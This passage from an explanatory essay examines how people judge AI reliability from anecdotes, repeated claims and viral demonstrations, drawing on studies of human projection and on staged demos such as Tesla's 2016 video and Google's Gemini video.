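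Musolff and colleagues think a story leads people to picture the company and recall others like it, which shifts their starting point before they weigh the analyst's opinion. People who then learn that the opinion is irrelevant discard it but keep the new starting point. Participants reported more vivid mental images after irrelevant stories than after irrelevant ratings, and when they described the company aloud, their tone of voice followed the direction of the story more closely.

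In another follow-up, the researchers replaced the glowing or damning descriptions with neutral facts about offices and products. The extra effect of a story fell to 0.87 points, which was not significantly different from zero, and they concluded that the effect depends on praise or blame. This is plausible, but the 95% confidence interval reached 2.41 points, the same as the extra effect of written stories in the main experiment, so neutral stories may have an extra effect too.

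People also cannot rely on how confident they feel to notice that an irrelevant story is still influencing them. In a separate experiment with 1,000 participants, average confidence was higher after an irrelevant story (41.6 out of 100) than after an irrelevant rating (37.6), although estimates were further from the truth after stories. In two other experiments, even people who said they had not used the irrelevant story were about one point off.

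### Corrected claims and repeated ones

Psychologists had found similar effects long before. In the continued influence effect, people accept a claim, learn that it is false, and go on reasoning with it, as *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* explains. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes the classic experiment, in which participants read about a warehouse fire and get the impression that flammable material stored there caused it. Some later learn that the storage space was empty, but many of them still mention the flammable material when they answer questions about the fire.

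Retracted claims keep their influence less consistently when people are forming an impression of a person. One explanation, from *Did he or didn’t he?*, is that a retracted claim may keep its influence only if it fits with everything else people have heard. If the same holds for AI, a false story about a chatbot inventing a source should last longer than one about a chatbot refusing to write a poem, because people have heard of many real cases of invented sources. Researchers disagree about how well corrections work on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, dispute an analysis of 75 studies that found almost no benefit.

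Repetition also makes claims more believable. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In a typical study, participants rated the truth of statements, some of which they had seen before. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, participants rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones. The average repeated statement would therefore be rated truer than about 64% of new ones. Results varied a lot between studies, so the effect in any one setting could be much larger or smaller.

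*A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists rumours, product claims and health information among the kinds of statement that seem truer when repeated. Bowes and Fazio (2026) report in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* that this effect can last a month and can appear even when a statement contradicts what people already know. The effect is weaker when people judge whether a statement is true the first time they see it. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* that repeated advertising claims gained no credibility among people who did this. It is therefore probably worth asking whether a screenshot is genuine when it first appears, even if no decision depends on it yet.

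Believing repeated claims can be sensible. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which this improves accuracy when the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. But when ten friends share the same screenshot of an AI system's failure, they usually haven't each checked it, and all ten copies show the same failure.

Neither the review experiment nor the company experiment was about AI. Their participants started with no opinion of the products. Most people already have some opinion of chatbots, which should weaken the effect of any one story. But people with strong feelings about AI may hold on to stories that fit those feelings.

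Direct evidence about AI is limited. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people described how their trust changed after they encountered hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. In these self-reports, mostly about people's own use, trust stayed the same for 49%, fell a little for 20%, and fell significantly for 31%. One participant, after looking at an example, felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given. In the interviews for *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), two participants began with lower trust in AI because of news about hallucinations and outdated data. Second-hand reports can therefore lower trust, but two cases are too few to tell how often this happens.

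### Which failures become stories

Suppose people use system A 10 million times and it errs in 2% of uses, while they use system B 1 million times and it errs in 10%. Suppose also that users of both systems post roughly 1 in 1,000 failures and 1 in 100,000 successes, since a success is rarely news.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures | 200,000 | 100,000 |
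| Successes | 9,800,000 | 900,000 |
| Posts about failures | 200 | 100 |
| Posts about successes | 98 | 9 |

Counting failure posts makes A look twice as bad as B, although A's error rate is a fifth of B's. Dividing by the number of uses corrects this here, since A has one failure post for every 50,000 uses and B has one for every 10,000. But most readers do not know how often people use each system, and a popular system will produce more embarrassing stories simply because more people use it.

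Comparing failure posts with success posts is not much better. Failures make up 67% of the posts about A and 92% of those about B, which correctly ranks A as more reliable but makes both systems look very unreliable. The ranking is correct only because the example gives both systems the same posting rates. If B is obscure and its users post only 1 failure in 10,000, there will be 10 posts about its failures and 9 about its successes. Failures will then make up only 53% of the posts about B, and it will look better than A.

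The share of failures that users post about probably differs between AI systems. Users can only post the failures they notice, and they prefer funny ones. A chatbot that recommends eating rocks will attract far more attention than one that gets a medication dose slightly wrong, though the wrong dose is more dangerous because someone might take it.

The selection effect can also make a bad system look excellent. Suppose enthusiasts post 1 success in 1,000 and 1 failure in 100,000. A now has 9,800 success posts and 2 failure posts, and B has 900 success posts and 1 failure post. Someone who reads these posts will think both systems are nearly perfect, although B fails one time in ten.

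### Bayes's rule for one report

Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. To apply it to a story about a failure, compare two possibilities. Say that a good system errs once in 1,000 uses and a poor one errs once in 20. Then

odds that the system is poor, after the story = odds before the story × (chance of hearing the story if the system is poor ÷ chance of hearing it if the system is good)

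The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which depends on how the story reached the listener as well as on what happened in it. Here are three ways someone might hear about the same blunder. Each example starts from a 1% chance that the system is poor (odds of 1 to 99).

| Route | Chance of hearing it if the system is good | Chance of hearing it if the system is poor | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is poor, after the story |
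|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague tried the system once and would have reported either result | 0.1% | 5% | 50 | 34% |
| A colleague tried it 200 times and mentions only failures | 18% | Almost 100% | 5.5 | 5% |
| People used it a billion times and posted 1 failure in 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1 | 1% |

In the last row, a good system produces a million failures and about 1,000 posts, and a poor one produces 50 million failures and about 50,000 posts. Someone is practically certain to post about a failure in either case, so a single story cannot help anyone tell the two systems apart.

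Even a superb system would easily produce such a story. If it errs once in a million uses, and one error in 1,000 gets posted, a billion uses produce 1,000 errors and, on average, one post. The chance of at least one post is then 63%. A poor system would almost certainly produce one, so the likelihood ratio between the two is only about 1.6. One blunder from a system with a billion uses is therefore almost no evidence about its error rate.

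The number of different blunders people post carries some information, since 50,000 posts suggest more errors than 1,000 do. But to judge reliability from it, a reader would need to know how often the system was used and what share of its blunders people post, and to see all the posts instead of the few that went viral.

The first row shows why a strong reaction to a failure can be reasonable. A failure on a single fair try should lower a person's confidence much more than a success should raise it, because good and poor systems both succeed most of the time. The likelihood ratio for a success is 0.999 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05 in favour of the good system, so it would take about 78 successes in a row to outweigh one failure. Someone who tries a chatbot once, gets a bad answer and gives up may be reasoning well about that kind of task, but would be wrong to apply the conclusion to every other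 task.

The review experiment resembles the first row, because the researchers chose the review at random and would have reported it whether it was good or bad. People seem to handle that case well, at least at first. The stories they hear about AI usually reach them in the other two ways, but they may react as if somebody had picked them at random.

Many details in a story are equally likely whatever the truth is, so their likelihood ratio is exactly one. A lawyer's age, the weather that day and the judge's sarcastic remark are not evidence of how often a chatbot invents cases. Yet such details can change beliefs. In *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026), participants had to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Some clues named a suspect, while others described the investigation and, as participants knew, were equally likely whichever suspect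 was guilty.

After an uninformative clue, participants often went back to exactly 50:50, even when the earlier clues had pointed strongly to one suspect. The researchers classed 37% of participants as habitually doing this. The figure was 22% when the same problem was about drawing coloured balls from urns, and 9% when the story was the same but participants got a plain message that there was no new information instead of the uninformative clues. This experiment wasn't about AI either. If people treat AI stories the same way, someone who has read a good set of test results could hear a long, colourful but uninformative anecdote and come away feeling that nobody knows whether the system is reliable.

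### When one story is strong evidence

A single story can refute a claim that something never happens. If a company says that its legal assistant cites only real decisions, one invented citation proves the claim wrong, no matter how many correct ones the assistant has produced. This matters most when one failure would be a disaster, because the person deciding then needs to know whether the failure can happen at all before asking how often.

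The story still has to be true, and a screenshot of a chat is easy to fake. If thousands of people enjoyed faking a failure, fake reports would turn up even if the failure were impossible, so an unchecked report would again have a likelihood ratio near one. A citation, at least, is easy to look up.

A story can also reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought of. Suppose a nurse reports that a chatbot gives the right dose when she enters a child's weight in kilograms and the wrong one when she enters it in pounds. Her report is weak evidence of how often the chatbot gets doses wrong in general, but other nurses now know what to test, and can do it in an afternoon. If they enter fifty weights in pounds and get fifty right answers, the error rate on that task is probably below 6%, and the company may have fixed the fault or the nurse may have mistyped. Three wrong answers would confirm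 a problem worth avoiding.

A story is strong evidence when it comes from a complete record. A colleague who kept all 40 summaries an AI system wrote, checked each one against the original and found errors in 6 has carried out a small test, which is more informative than an anecdote such as "it got one of my summaries badly wrong". The observed error rate is 15%, and the true rate for summaries like these is probably between about 6% and 30%. That range is wide, but it would rule out a claim of 99% accuracy on that work.

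### Questions to put to a story

People who pass on a claim tend to leave out what a listener would need to weigh it. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) had participants listen to economic forecasts, some well supported and some poorly supported, and pass them on in voice messages. Other people then listened to either the original forecasts or the messages. Passing a forecast on removed 34% of the information about what it predicted and 91% of the information about how well supported it was. People who heard the messages could hardly tell well-supported forecasts from poorly supported ones.

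The people who recorded the messages remembered how well supported the forecasts were and could say so when the researchers asked. Most had thought this information at least as easy to pass on as the prediction, but it did not come to mind while they were talking. When the researchers put a reminder on the recording screen, the difference between the two kinds of loss disappeared. Someone telling a story about a chatbot may likewise know the missing details and supply them if a listener asks.

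- Which system was it, and which version? "ChatGPT" covers many models, and the free one may do worse than the paid one.
- When did it happen? A story that has been going round for two years may describe a fault that no longer exists, or praise a feature that has changed.
- How many tries did it take? One failure in one try and one failure in 200 are very different evidence, as the likelihood ratios of 50 and 5.5 show. The same goes for a brilliant poem that was the best of thirty.
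- Who chose this case, and would they have mentioned it if it had gone the other way? A colleague answering a direct question about yesterday's work is close to a random draw. A post that reached a stranger through a million shares is about as far from one as possible.
- What did the teller check, and against what? Someone who says that a chatbot "got everything right" may have read the answer and found it convincing. Someone who says that it got something wrong may be mistaken too. It helps to see the full request as well as the answer, because a screenshot can leave out an earlier instruction to answer wrongly on purpose.

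## Judging the rest from one success or failure

A person who believes a story about an AI system still has to work out what it implies about other tasks. ChatGPT once passed a business school exam in operations management, and it also miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Someone who had heard only about the exam might have trusted it to proofread a letter, while someone who had heard only about the miscount might not have trusted it with anything. Both would have been reasoning as if ChatGPT were a person, since most people who can pass such an exam can also spell.

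Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit "human projection", meaning that people assume what is easy or hard for humans is also easy or hard for an AI system.

### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux start with how people judge one another. In what they call the ability model, each person has a single level of ability in a subject, and each task in that subject has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task was hard, and a failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task was easy. Designers of school tests make much the same assumptions when they estimate a pupil's ability from their answers.

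Suppose a strong pupil gets 99% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 80% and 20%. A teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak, sees one answer, and uses Bayes's rule to update that estimate.

| The pupil's one answer | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Chance that the pupil is strong, after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, right | 99% | 80% | 55% |
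| Easy question, wrong | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Hard question, right | 70% | 20% | 78% |
| Hard question, wrong | 30% | 80% | 27% |

The easy mistake moves the teacher furthest, and the hard success moves the teacher more than the hard failure does. This is good reasoning about pupils. It goes wrong for an AI system to the extent that "easy" and "hard" mean something different for the system, which Dreyfuss and Raux write as

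perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, people treat the system exactly as the teacher treats the pupil.

### What people expected of ChatGPT in mathematics

To measure projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans poorly predicted AI performance. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school, and defined a question's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. Adults scored 67% on average, while an August 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 82%. ChatGPT failed about one question in five, regardless of how hard people found the questions.

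Participants then earned money for accurate predictions. A group of 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. On average, people expected ChatGPT to be right 80% of the time, almost exactly its actual score. But they overestimated its accuracy on easy questions, expecting about 90% on the easiest, and underestimated it on hard ones, expecting 65% on the hardest. Measuring only their general trust in ChatGPT's mathematics would have made them seem almost perfectly calibrated.

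Participants also saw how ChatGPT had done on one question and then revised their estimate for another, which was always hard. A success on a hard question raised their estimates by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, based on the line Dreyfuss and Raux fitted to the data. A failure on an easy question lowered estimates by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Successes on hard questions may have mattered more here because they were more similar to the hard question participants were predicting.

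### All or nothing

In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at which work people hand over to an AI. People solved grade-school problems 78% of the time and high-school problems 23% of the time, while the AI solved both kinds 66% of the time. Participants practised on 60 problems, picking a person or the AI for each and seeing whether their pick succeeded, and then assigned ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to give the high-school problems to the AI and the grade-school problems to people.

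For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo, and produced its text as if somebody were typing. The other 58 used the same AI, described neutrally as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% handed over everything and 55% chose the best plan, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

Dreyfuss and Raux had predicted this from their model. Someone who projects fully can never settle on splitting the work between people and the AI. If the AI beats people on high-school problems, that person concludes that it has more ability and must also beat them on grade-school problems. If it seems to have less ability than people, they stop using it for anything. Stopping is also self-sustaining, because people who don't use a system see none of its results and can correct their opinion only with more stories.

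The groups were small, and 34% of 59 is about 20 people. In an earlier run with 309 participants, fewer people also handed everything over to the black box, but the share choosing the best plan did not rise. Dreyfuss and Raux thought many of those participants had misjudged how hard the problems were for people, so they labelled the problems by school level and ran the experiment again. I would put more weight on the drop in handing everything over, which appeared both times, than on the jump from 55% to 73%.

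Handing everything to the AI was also a fairly small mistake. On average it yielded 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best plan. Giving everything to people would have yielded 10.1.

A human-like presentation does not always have an effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 815 people passages about AI and found that human-like wording made no substantial difference to how they saw AI. Reading a passage is a much weaker experience than working through 60 problems with an AI called Morgan, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that journalists' wording matters less than how a product presents itself, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

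### Two useless answers

The parenting website ParentData.org has a chatbot named Dewey, which responds to each question by choosing from a stock of answers that the site's staff have checked. The answers are therefore sound, but Dewey sometimes chooses the wrong one. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back and advice on brands of baby food are both useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

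Dreyfuss and Raux based an experiment on this difference. They assembled five pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same thing and got answers that parents rated equally useless. Other parents rated how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question that way, and one answer in each pair scored much lower. Then 905 current or expecting parents each read three conversations in which Dewey was helpful and two in which it was not. Half saw the more reasonable failures and half saw the stranger ones.

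The stranger failures reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a large collection of parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of those who had seen reasonable failures and 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second had used it, or about 15 people and 6 people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

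Dreyfuss and Raux treat the stronger reaction to strange errors as a misjudgement, because Dewey's answers are mostly very useful and one strange error is weak evidence of how often it fails. That seems right for this chatbot. Strange errors are also safer, since a parent who asks about car seats can easily see that advice on baby food doesn't answer the question.

They do not call projection a bias. Most users know almost nothing about how a system works, so guessing from how a person would do is a sensible place to start when they have no better information.

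### Which answers change which beliefs

Outside mathematics, people have to decide which tasks are related at all. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people follow the human generalization function. Given a question, a model's answer to it, and a second question, the function returns people's belief about whether the model will answer the second correctly.

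Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics, moral philosophy and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants kept their original estimate. Seeing a model correctly answer a question about a television comedy, for example, gives people little information about its arithmetic. So the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's beliefs, and mostly used those.

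The trained model could predict people's reactions fairly well. It predicted a 46% chance of a change in belief after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for everyday pairs, since the training data favoured pairs that mattered, but the gap is still informative. For example, people are unlikely to revise their view of an AI system's chemistry after it correctly answers a basic question about colour, but are more likely to if it gets that question wrong.

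Among the pairs that did change beliefs, people were often misled. For example, after seeing a model correctly track which players had swapped positions in a football team, people raised their estimate of its chances on a nearly identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

People evidently don't apply every result to every task, which complicates the idea that they see an AI as having one general ability. But they do seem to expect an AI's abilities to be more closely linked than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the people on each topic.

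Before seeing any scores, participants expected the AI to beat them by much more than another person would. Most then learned the true scores after every set. They still expected skill at one topic to carry over to others more for an AI than for a person, though the true scores didn't justify this. Kelly and colleagues call this expectation of one unified intelligence a "general intelligence" bias. After 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points out of 12 above equally accurate people. They noticed some strengths and weaknesses but underestimated how large the differences were.

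### When the better model does worse

Wrong expectations matter because people choose what to ask. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's human-deployed performance, its average success on the questions people actually give it:

performance of model f = sum over all questions x of h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

The term t(x, f(x)) is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The term h(x | f) is the share of people's requests to f that consist of x. It depends on f because people choose their questions partly based on what they believe f can do.

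Their example has two models. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn before multivariable. Suppose users correctly see that A can do only arithmetic, but conclude from B's successes that it can do all mathematics and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem.

| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | Score on a fixed test with equal shares | Score on the questions people give it |
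|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 33% | 100% |
| Model B | Right | Wrong | Right | 67% | 67% |

B can correctly answer every question that A can, and more, yet a third of the answers its users get are wrong, while A's users get no wrong answers. Honest users would therefore tell their friends that A never fails and that B often does.

A is more useful than B only if a wrong answer wastes more time than a right answer saves. With ten questions of each kind, A gives 10 right answers and leaves 20 questions to the user, while B gives 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If a right answer saves an hour and a wrong one wastes c hours, A saves 10 hours and B saves 20 − 10c, so A saves more when c is greater than 1. That is likely for medicine doses and unlikely for party games.

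Vafa and colleagues found some sign of this pattern among eight real models. They used their trained model to simulate people's beliefs and scored how well those beliefs matched each model's actual answers. When errors and correct answers counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable model, scored best (0.569). When errors were weighted to reflect someone who relies on a model only if at least 99% sure it will be right, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best (0.392). Those two scores are close, and the results rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions. At a 90% threshold, GPT-4 still scored best. It is mathematically certain that better models can do worse when people decide how to use them, but this is thin evidence of how often that happens.

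### Newer models

All of these systems are old, and current models would not miss a fifth of those school mathematics questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on questions that nearly all of its human raters could answer, and found 98% accuracy in mathematics and algorithms.

How hard a task is for people can still be a bad guide to how hard it is for a model. In the same test, the models scored lowest, at 83%, on questions about images, the category people found easiest. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, the models tended to do better where people did worse (rank correlation −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect reversal). People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but among the hardest tasks for the models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large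 Language Models* (2025) reports that in word puzzles, models missed "data", "toon" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although over 80% of people found them.

Projection works well for other kinds of task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems in abductive reasoning, or inferring the most likely explanation. The share of people who got a problem right was 85% when at least three quarters of the models also got it right, and 49% when at least three quarters of the models got it wrong. Someone who guessed that the models would struggle where people struggle would have done well on these problems but badly on counting objects, and it is hard to tell in advance which kind of task a new one is.

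### Whether people predict better now

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides the best reason to think that projection matters less than it did. The researchers showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complicated. Participants then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail on complicated ones bid 25, a difference that chance could easily produce.

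The researchers had expected easy failures to put people off more than hard ones. On a questionnaire, easy failures did lower people's expectations of AI more, so projection may have changed what people believed without much changing what they would pay. The gap in bids was also clear among people who had seen five failures and who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, the group most likely to depend on a friend's story.

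Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can cope with a strange pattern of errors if they can see what the pattern is. Calculators are nothing like people, but this doesn't bother anyone because everybody knows what calculators can do. Participants in this experiment could easily see the pattern because they watched all ten attempts in order of difficulty and then got a summary. Someone who only hears about one failure in conversation can't see the pattern.

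In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), 300 people made choices about money, such as how much to gamble or give away, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Their predictions were closer to what people chose on average than to what GPT-4o chose, and each person's predictions leaned towards their own choices. Participants with more experience of AI did not predict better. The study tested predictions of GPT-4o's preferences, not its correctness, but it suggests that using chatbots does not by itself stop people from projecting their own preferences onto them.

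*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) similarly found that people got worse at predicting a chatbot's behavioural traits after reading its replies. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks, which resembles the excessive trust in ChatGPT on easy mathematics. None of these studies asked people the same questions in different years, so they can't show whether the public as a whole is getting better at judging AI.

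### What happens when the story is passed on

People tend to retell AI blunders that a child would avoid and feats that few adults could manage. In the teacher's table, these two kinds of answer shift beliefs the most, so listeners hear mostly about the cases they are most inclined to over-interpret. They take a miscount of the letters in "strawberry" as proof that the system is stupid, or a passed exam as proof that it is competent in general.

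A blunder probably affects people's wider judgment of an AI system more than a success does. The judgments Vafa and colleagues collected suggest that wrong answers change beliefs about other questions more often than right ones do, and a person put off by a blunder stops collecting evidence. Passing an examination is more dangerous in a different way, because it encourages people to hand over related tasks without checking the work. A person who passes a law examination can nearly always look up whether a court decision exists, but a chatbot that passes the same examination may still invent one.

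People also apply stories about one AI system to others. Many say that "AI" can't do something when they mean that one chatbot failed at it once. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday questions with a hidden catch, such as the one in its title, where the car has to get there too. Some of the weaker models tended to fail on the same questions, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed on quite different ones. Hearing that one chatbot fell for a trick question is therefore poor evidence about whether another would.

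Trying a system only partly corrects the impression people got from what they first heard about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 participants read a web page that oversold, undersold or accurately described a model, and then did three tasks with it. Their impressions became more accurate, but those who had read the page overselling the model still thought better of it than those who had read the page underselling it. A friend's enthusiasm could well have a similar effect, although the experiment did not test that.

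The most useful thing a friend can pass on is where a system succeeds and fails. "It's fine for emails, but it makes up court cases" takes no longer to say than "it's brilliant" or "it's useless", and it leaves the listener much less to guess about other tasks. For a task nobody has mentioned, the safest course is to test the system on cases with known answers, as nurses could do by checking a chatbot's doses for children against correct ones.

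## Judging a demonstration that has gone viral

A recorded demonstration looks like better evidence than a story, because viewers see the system do the task. A genuine recording proves that the system can do that task at least once. But whoever made the recording chose the task, the conditions and the take, and a widely shared clip rarely comes with details of those choices.

A demonstration can mislead even when every frame is real. The makers may have picked the best of many attempts, cut out waiting time, kept a human operator out of sight, or prepared the system for one particular task. The result may also be sound but its description exaggerated.

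### The best of sixty takes

If a system succeeds at a task once in 20 tries on average and a company records 60 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 95% (1 − 0.95^60). The company can expect three successes and publish the best one. Viewers who see only that video can't tell that the system usually fails.

The number of takes needed for a 95% chance of one success is roughly three divided by the success rate.

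| Success rate per try | Takes needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

Bayes's rule leads to the same conclusion. If a viewer knows that the company tried only once, a success is 19 times as likely from a system that works 95% of the time as from one that works 5% of the time. If the company tried 60 times, at least one success is only about 1.05 times as likely from the better system, so the clip hardly helps to tell the two apart.

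Retakes are much easier for some systems than for others. A company can run a chatbot 299 times in an afternoon, while 299 takes with a car or a humanoid robot need a crew and much more time. The public can also pick out an unusually good result without meaning to, when thousands of people make the same request and one of them gets a brilliant answer and posts it.

A long unbroken recording is much harder to get by luck than a short one. A system that succeeds half the time will manage 20 successes in a row about once in a million attempts, and making 60 attempts at such a run would raise the odds only to about 1 in 17,000.

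Tesla's 2016 self-driving video is a well-documented example of how a smooth demonstration can leave out failed attempts. Fortune (2023) describes nearly four minutes of a Tesla driving through side streets and along a highway while the man in the driver's seat never touches the wheel. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that the car drove itself with "no human input at all". In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, which carries a Reuters report, he said that drivers had taken control during test runs and that a test car had hit a fence in Tesla's car park while the team was trying to show it parking with nobody inside.

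California makes companies report how often safety drivers take over from self-driving cars on its roads. *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* (Harris, 2017) reports that Tesla recorded 182 takeovers in 550 miles for the whole of 2016, or about one every three miles. Nearly all of them happened in four cars over one long weekend in October, when Harris wrote that Tesla was "possibly" filming a promotional video. If takeovers came at random at that rate, about one ten-mile drive in 27 would have none, so a team could expect to film a drive without a takeover within a few days.

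### Routes learned in advance

Elluswamy also testified that the car in the video followed a predetermined route, from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, using 3D mapping. Asked whether the video showed what a production car could do at the time, he answered, "It does not." He said the aim was to portray what Tesla could build into the system. That is a normal aim for a prototype, but the video's opening text told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A customer could easily have concluded that the car on sale would do the same on any street.

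A race in 2026 raised the same problem more openly. On 19 April a humanoid robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. Clips of the run spread online. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) reports that Lightning also crashed into a barricade, fell, and waited for its handlers to stand it up. Every robot ran its own rehearsed course with a support crew behind it, and the organisers said only 38% of the entries ran without a remote pilot.

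Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told the magazine that people confuse performance with competence. A person who can run a half marathon can also get through a crowd without knocking anyone over, but the race did not test whether Lightning can. Dreyfuss and Raux call this habit human projection, and a video of a robot with legs and a head probably encourages it more than a screenshot of a chatbot does.

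Preparing a robot for a demonstration misleads viewers only if their own situation is different. Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots at Oregon State University, says the unpiloted robots had "specialized autonomy," which he compares to a car's ability to follow a lane. That may be all a warehouse manager needs if the robot will walk the same aisles every night, but a family that wants help with the laundry needs a robot that can work in an unfamiliar house.

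### Missing prompts and missing pauses

In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seems to respond at once to speech and live video. A person holds up a rubber duck, shuffles cups with a ball under one of them, and puts down a map, while Gemini appears to chat about what is happening.

BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* explains that Google's staff gave Gemini still images and typed prompts, rather than live video and speech, then sped up the responses. When Gemini could not tell from a picture what a toy duck was made of, they typed that it squeaked when squeezed. They also described the guess-the-country game that Gemini appears to invent in the video after seeing a map, and supplied examples of a right and a wrong guess.

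Google had explained much of this on the day of the release. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on Google's developer blog, included the prompts. Before the cup trick, Chen gave the model two worked examples that tracked the ball's position after each swap, such as "empty, ball, empty". To get the model to recognise rock, paper, scissors from photographs of a hand, he added the hint that it was a game. He also wrote that Gemini did not always get the cups right and sometimes seemed to make mistakes when two empty cups changed places, so the video also involved some selection of the best takes.

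Robison (2023) reports in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* that Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real", saying that the prompts and responses were genuine and that Google had only shortened parts. Her defence covers the model's words, but viewers also came away with false beliefs about speed and live video. How much this mattered depended on what they wanted to do. Someone who needed a description of a photograph had learned something useful, unlike someone who hoped to point a phone at a leaking tap and get spoken help during the repair.

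### People at the controls

In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at a party for investors and fans near Los Angeles. *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (Los Angeles Times, 2024), a Bloomberg report, cites people familiar with the matter who said employees elsewhere oversaw many of these exchanges. The robots did walk on their own using AI. One person said Musk had asked for the robots about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to get the software ready.

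Musk did not mention the robots' human operators on the webcast, though one video apparently shows a robot bartender acknowledging that a human was assisting it. Gene Munster, an investor who attended, said he had been "fooled" but still thought the event offered a glimpse of the robots' potential. That is fair for the hardware, since a robot that pours a drink under remote control has hands good enough for the task. The demonstration doesn't show whether its software could do the same.

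After one such episode, people suspect remote operators in other demonstrations. In December 2025 an Optimus robot in Miami knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Viewers speculated that a remote operator had been taking off a virtual-reality headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, found no confirmation of what had happened. Musk has said that other clips of the robot, including one of it practising martial arts, show AI controlling it.

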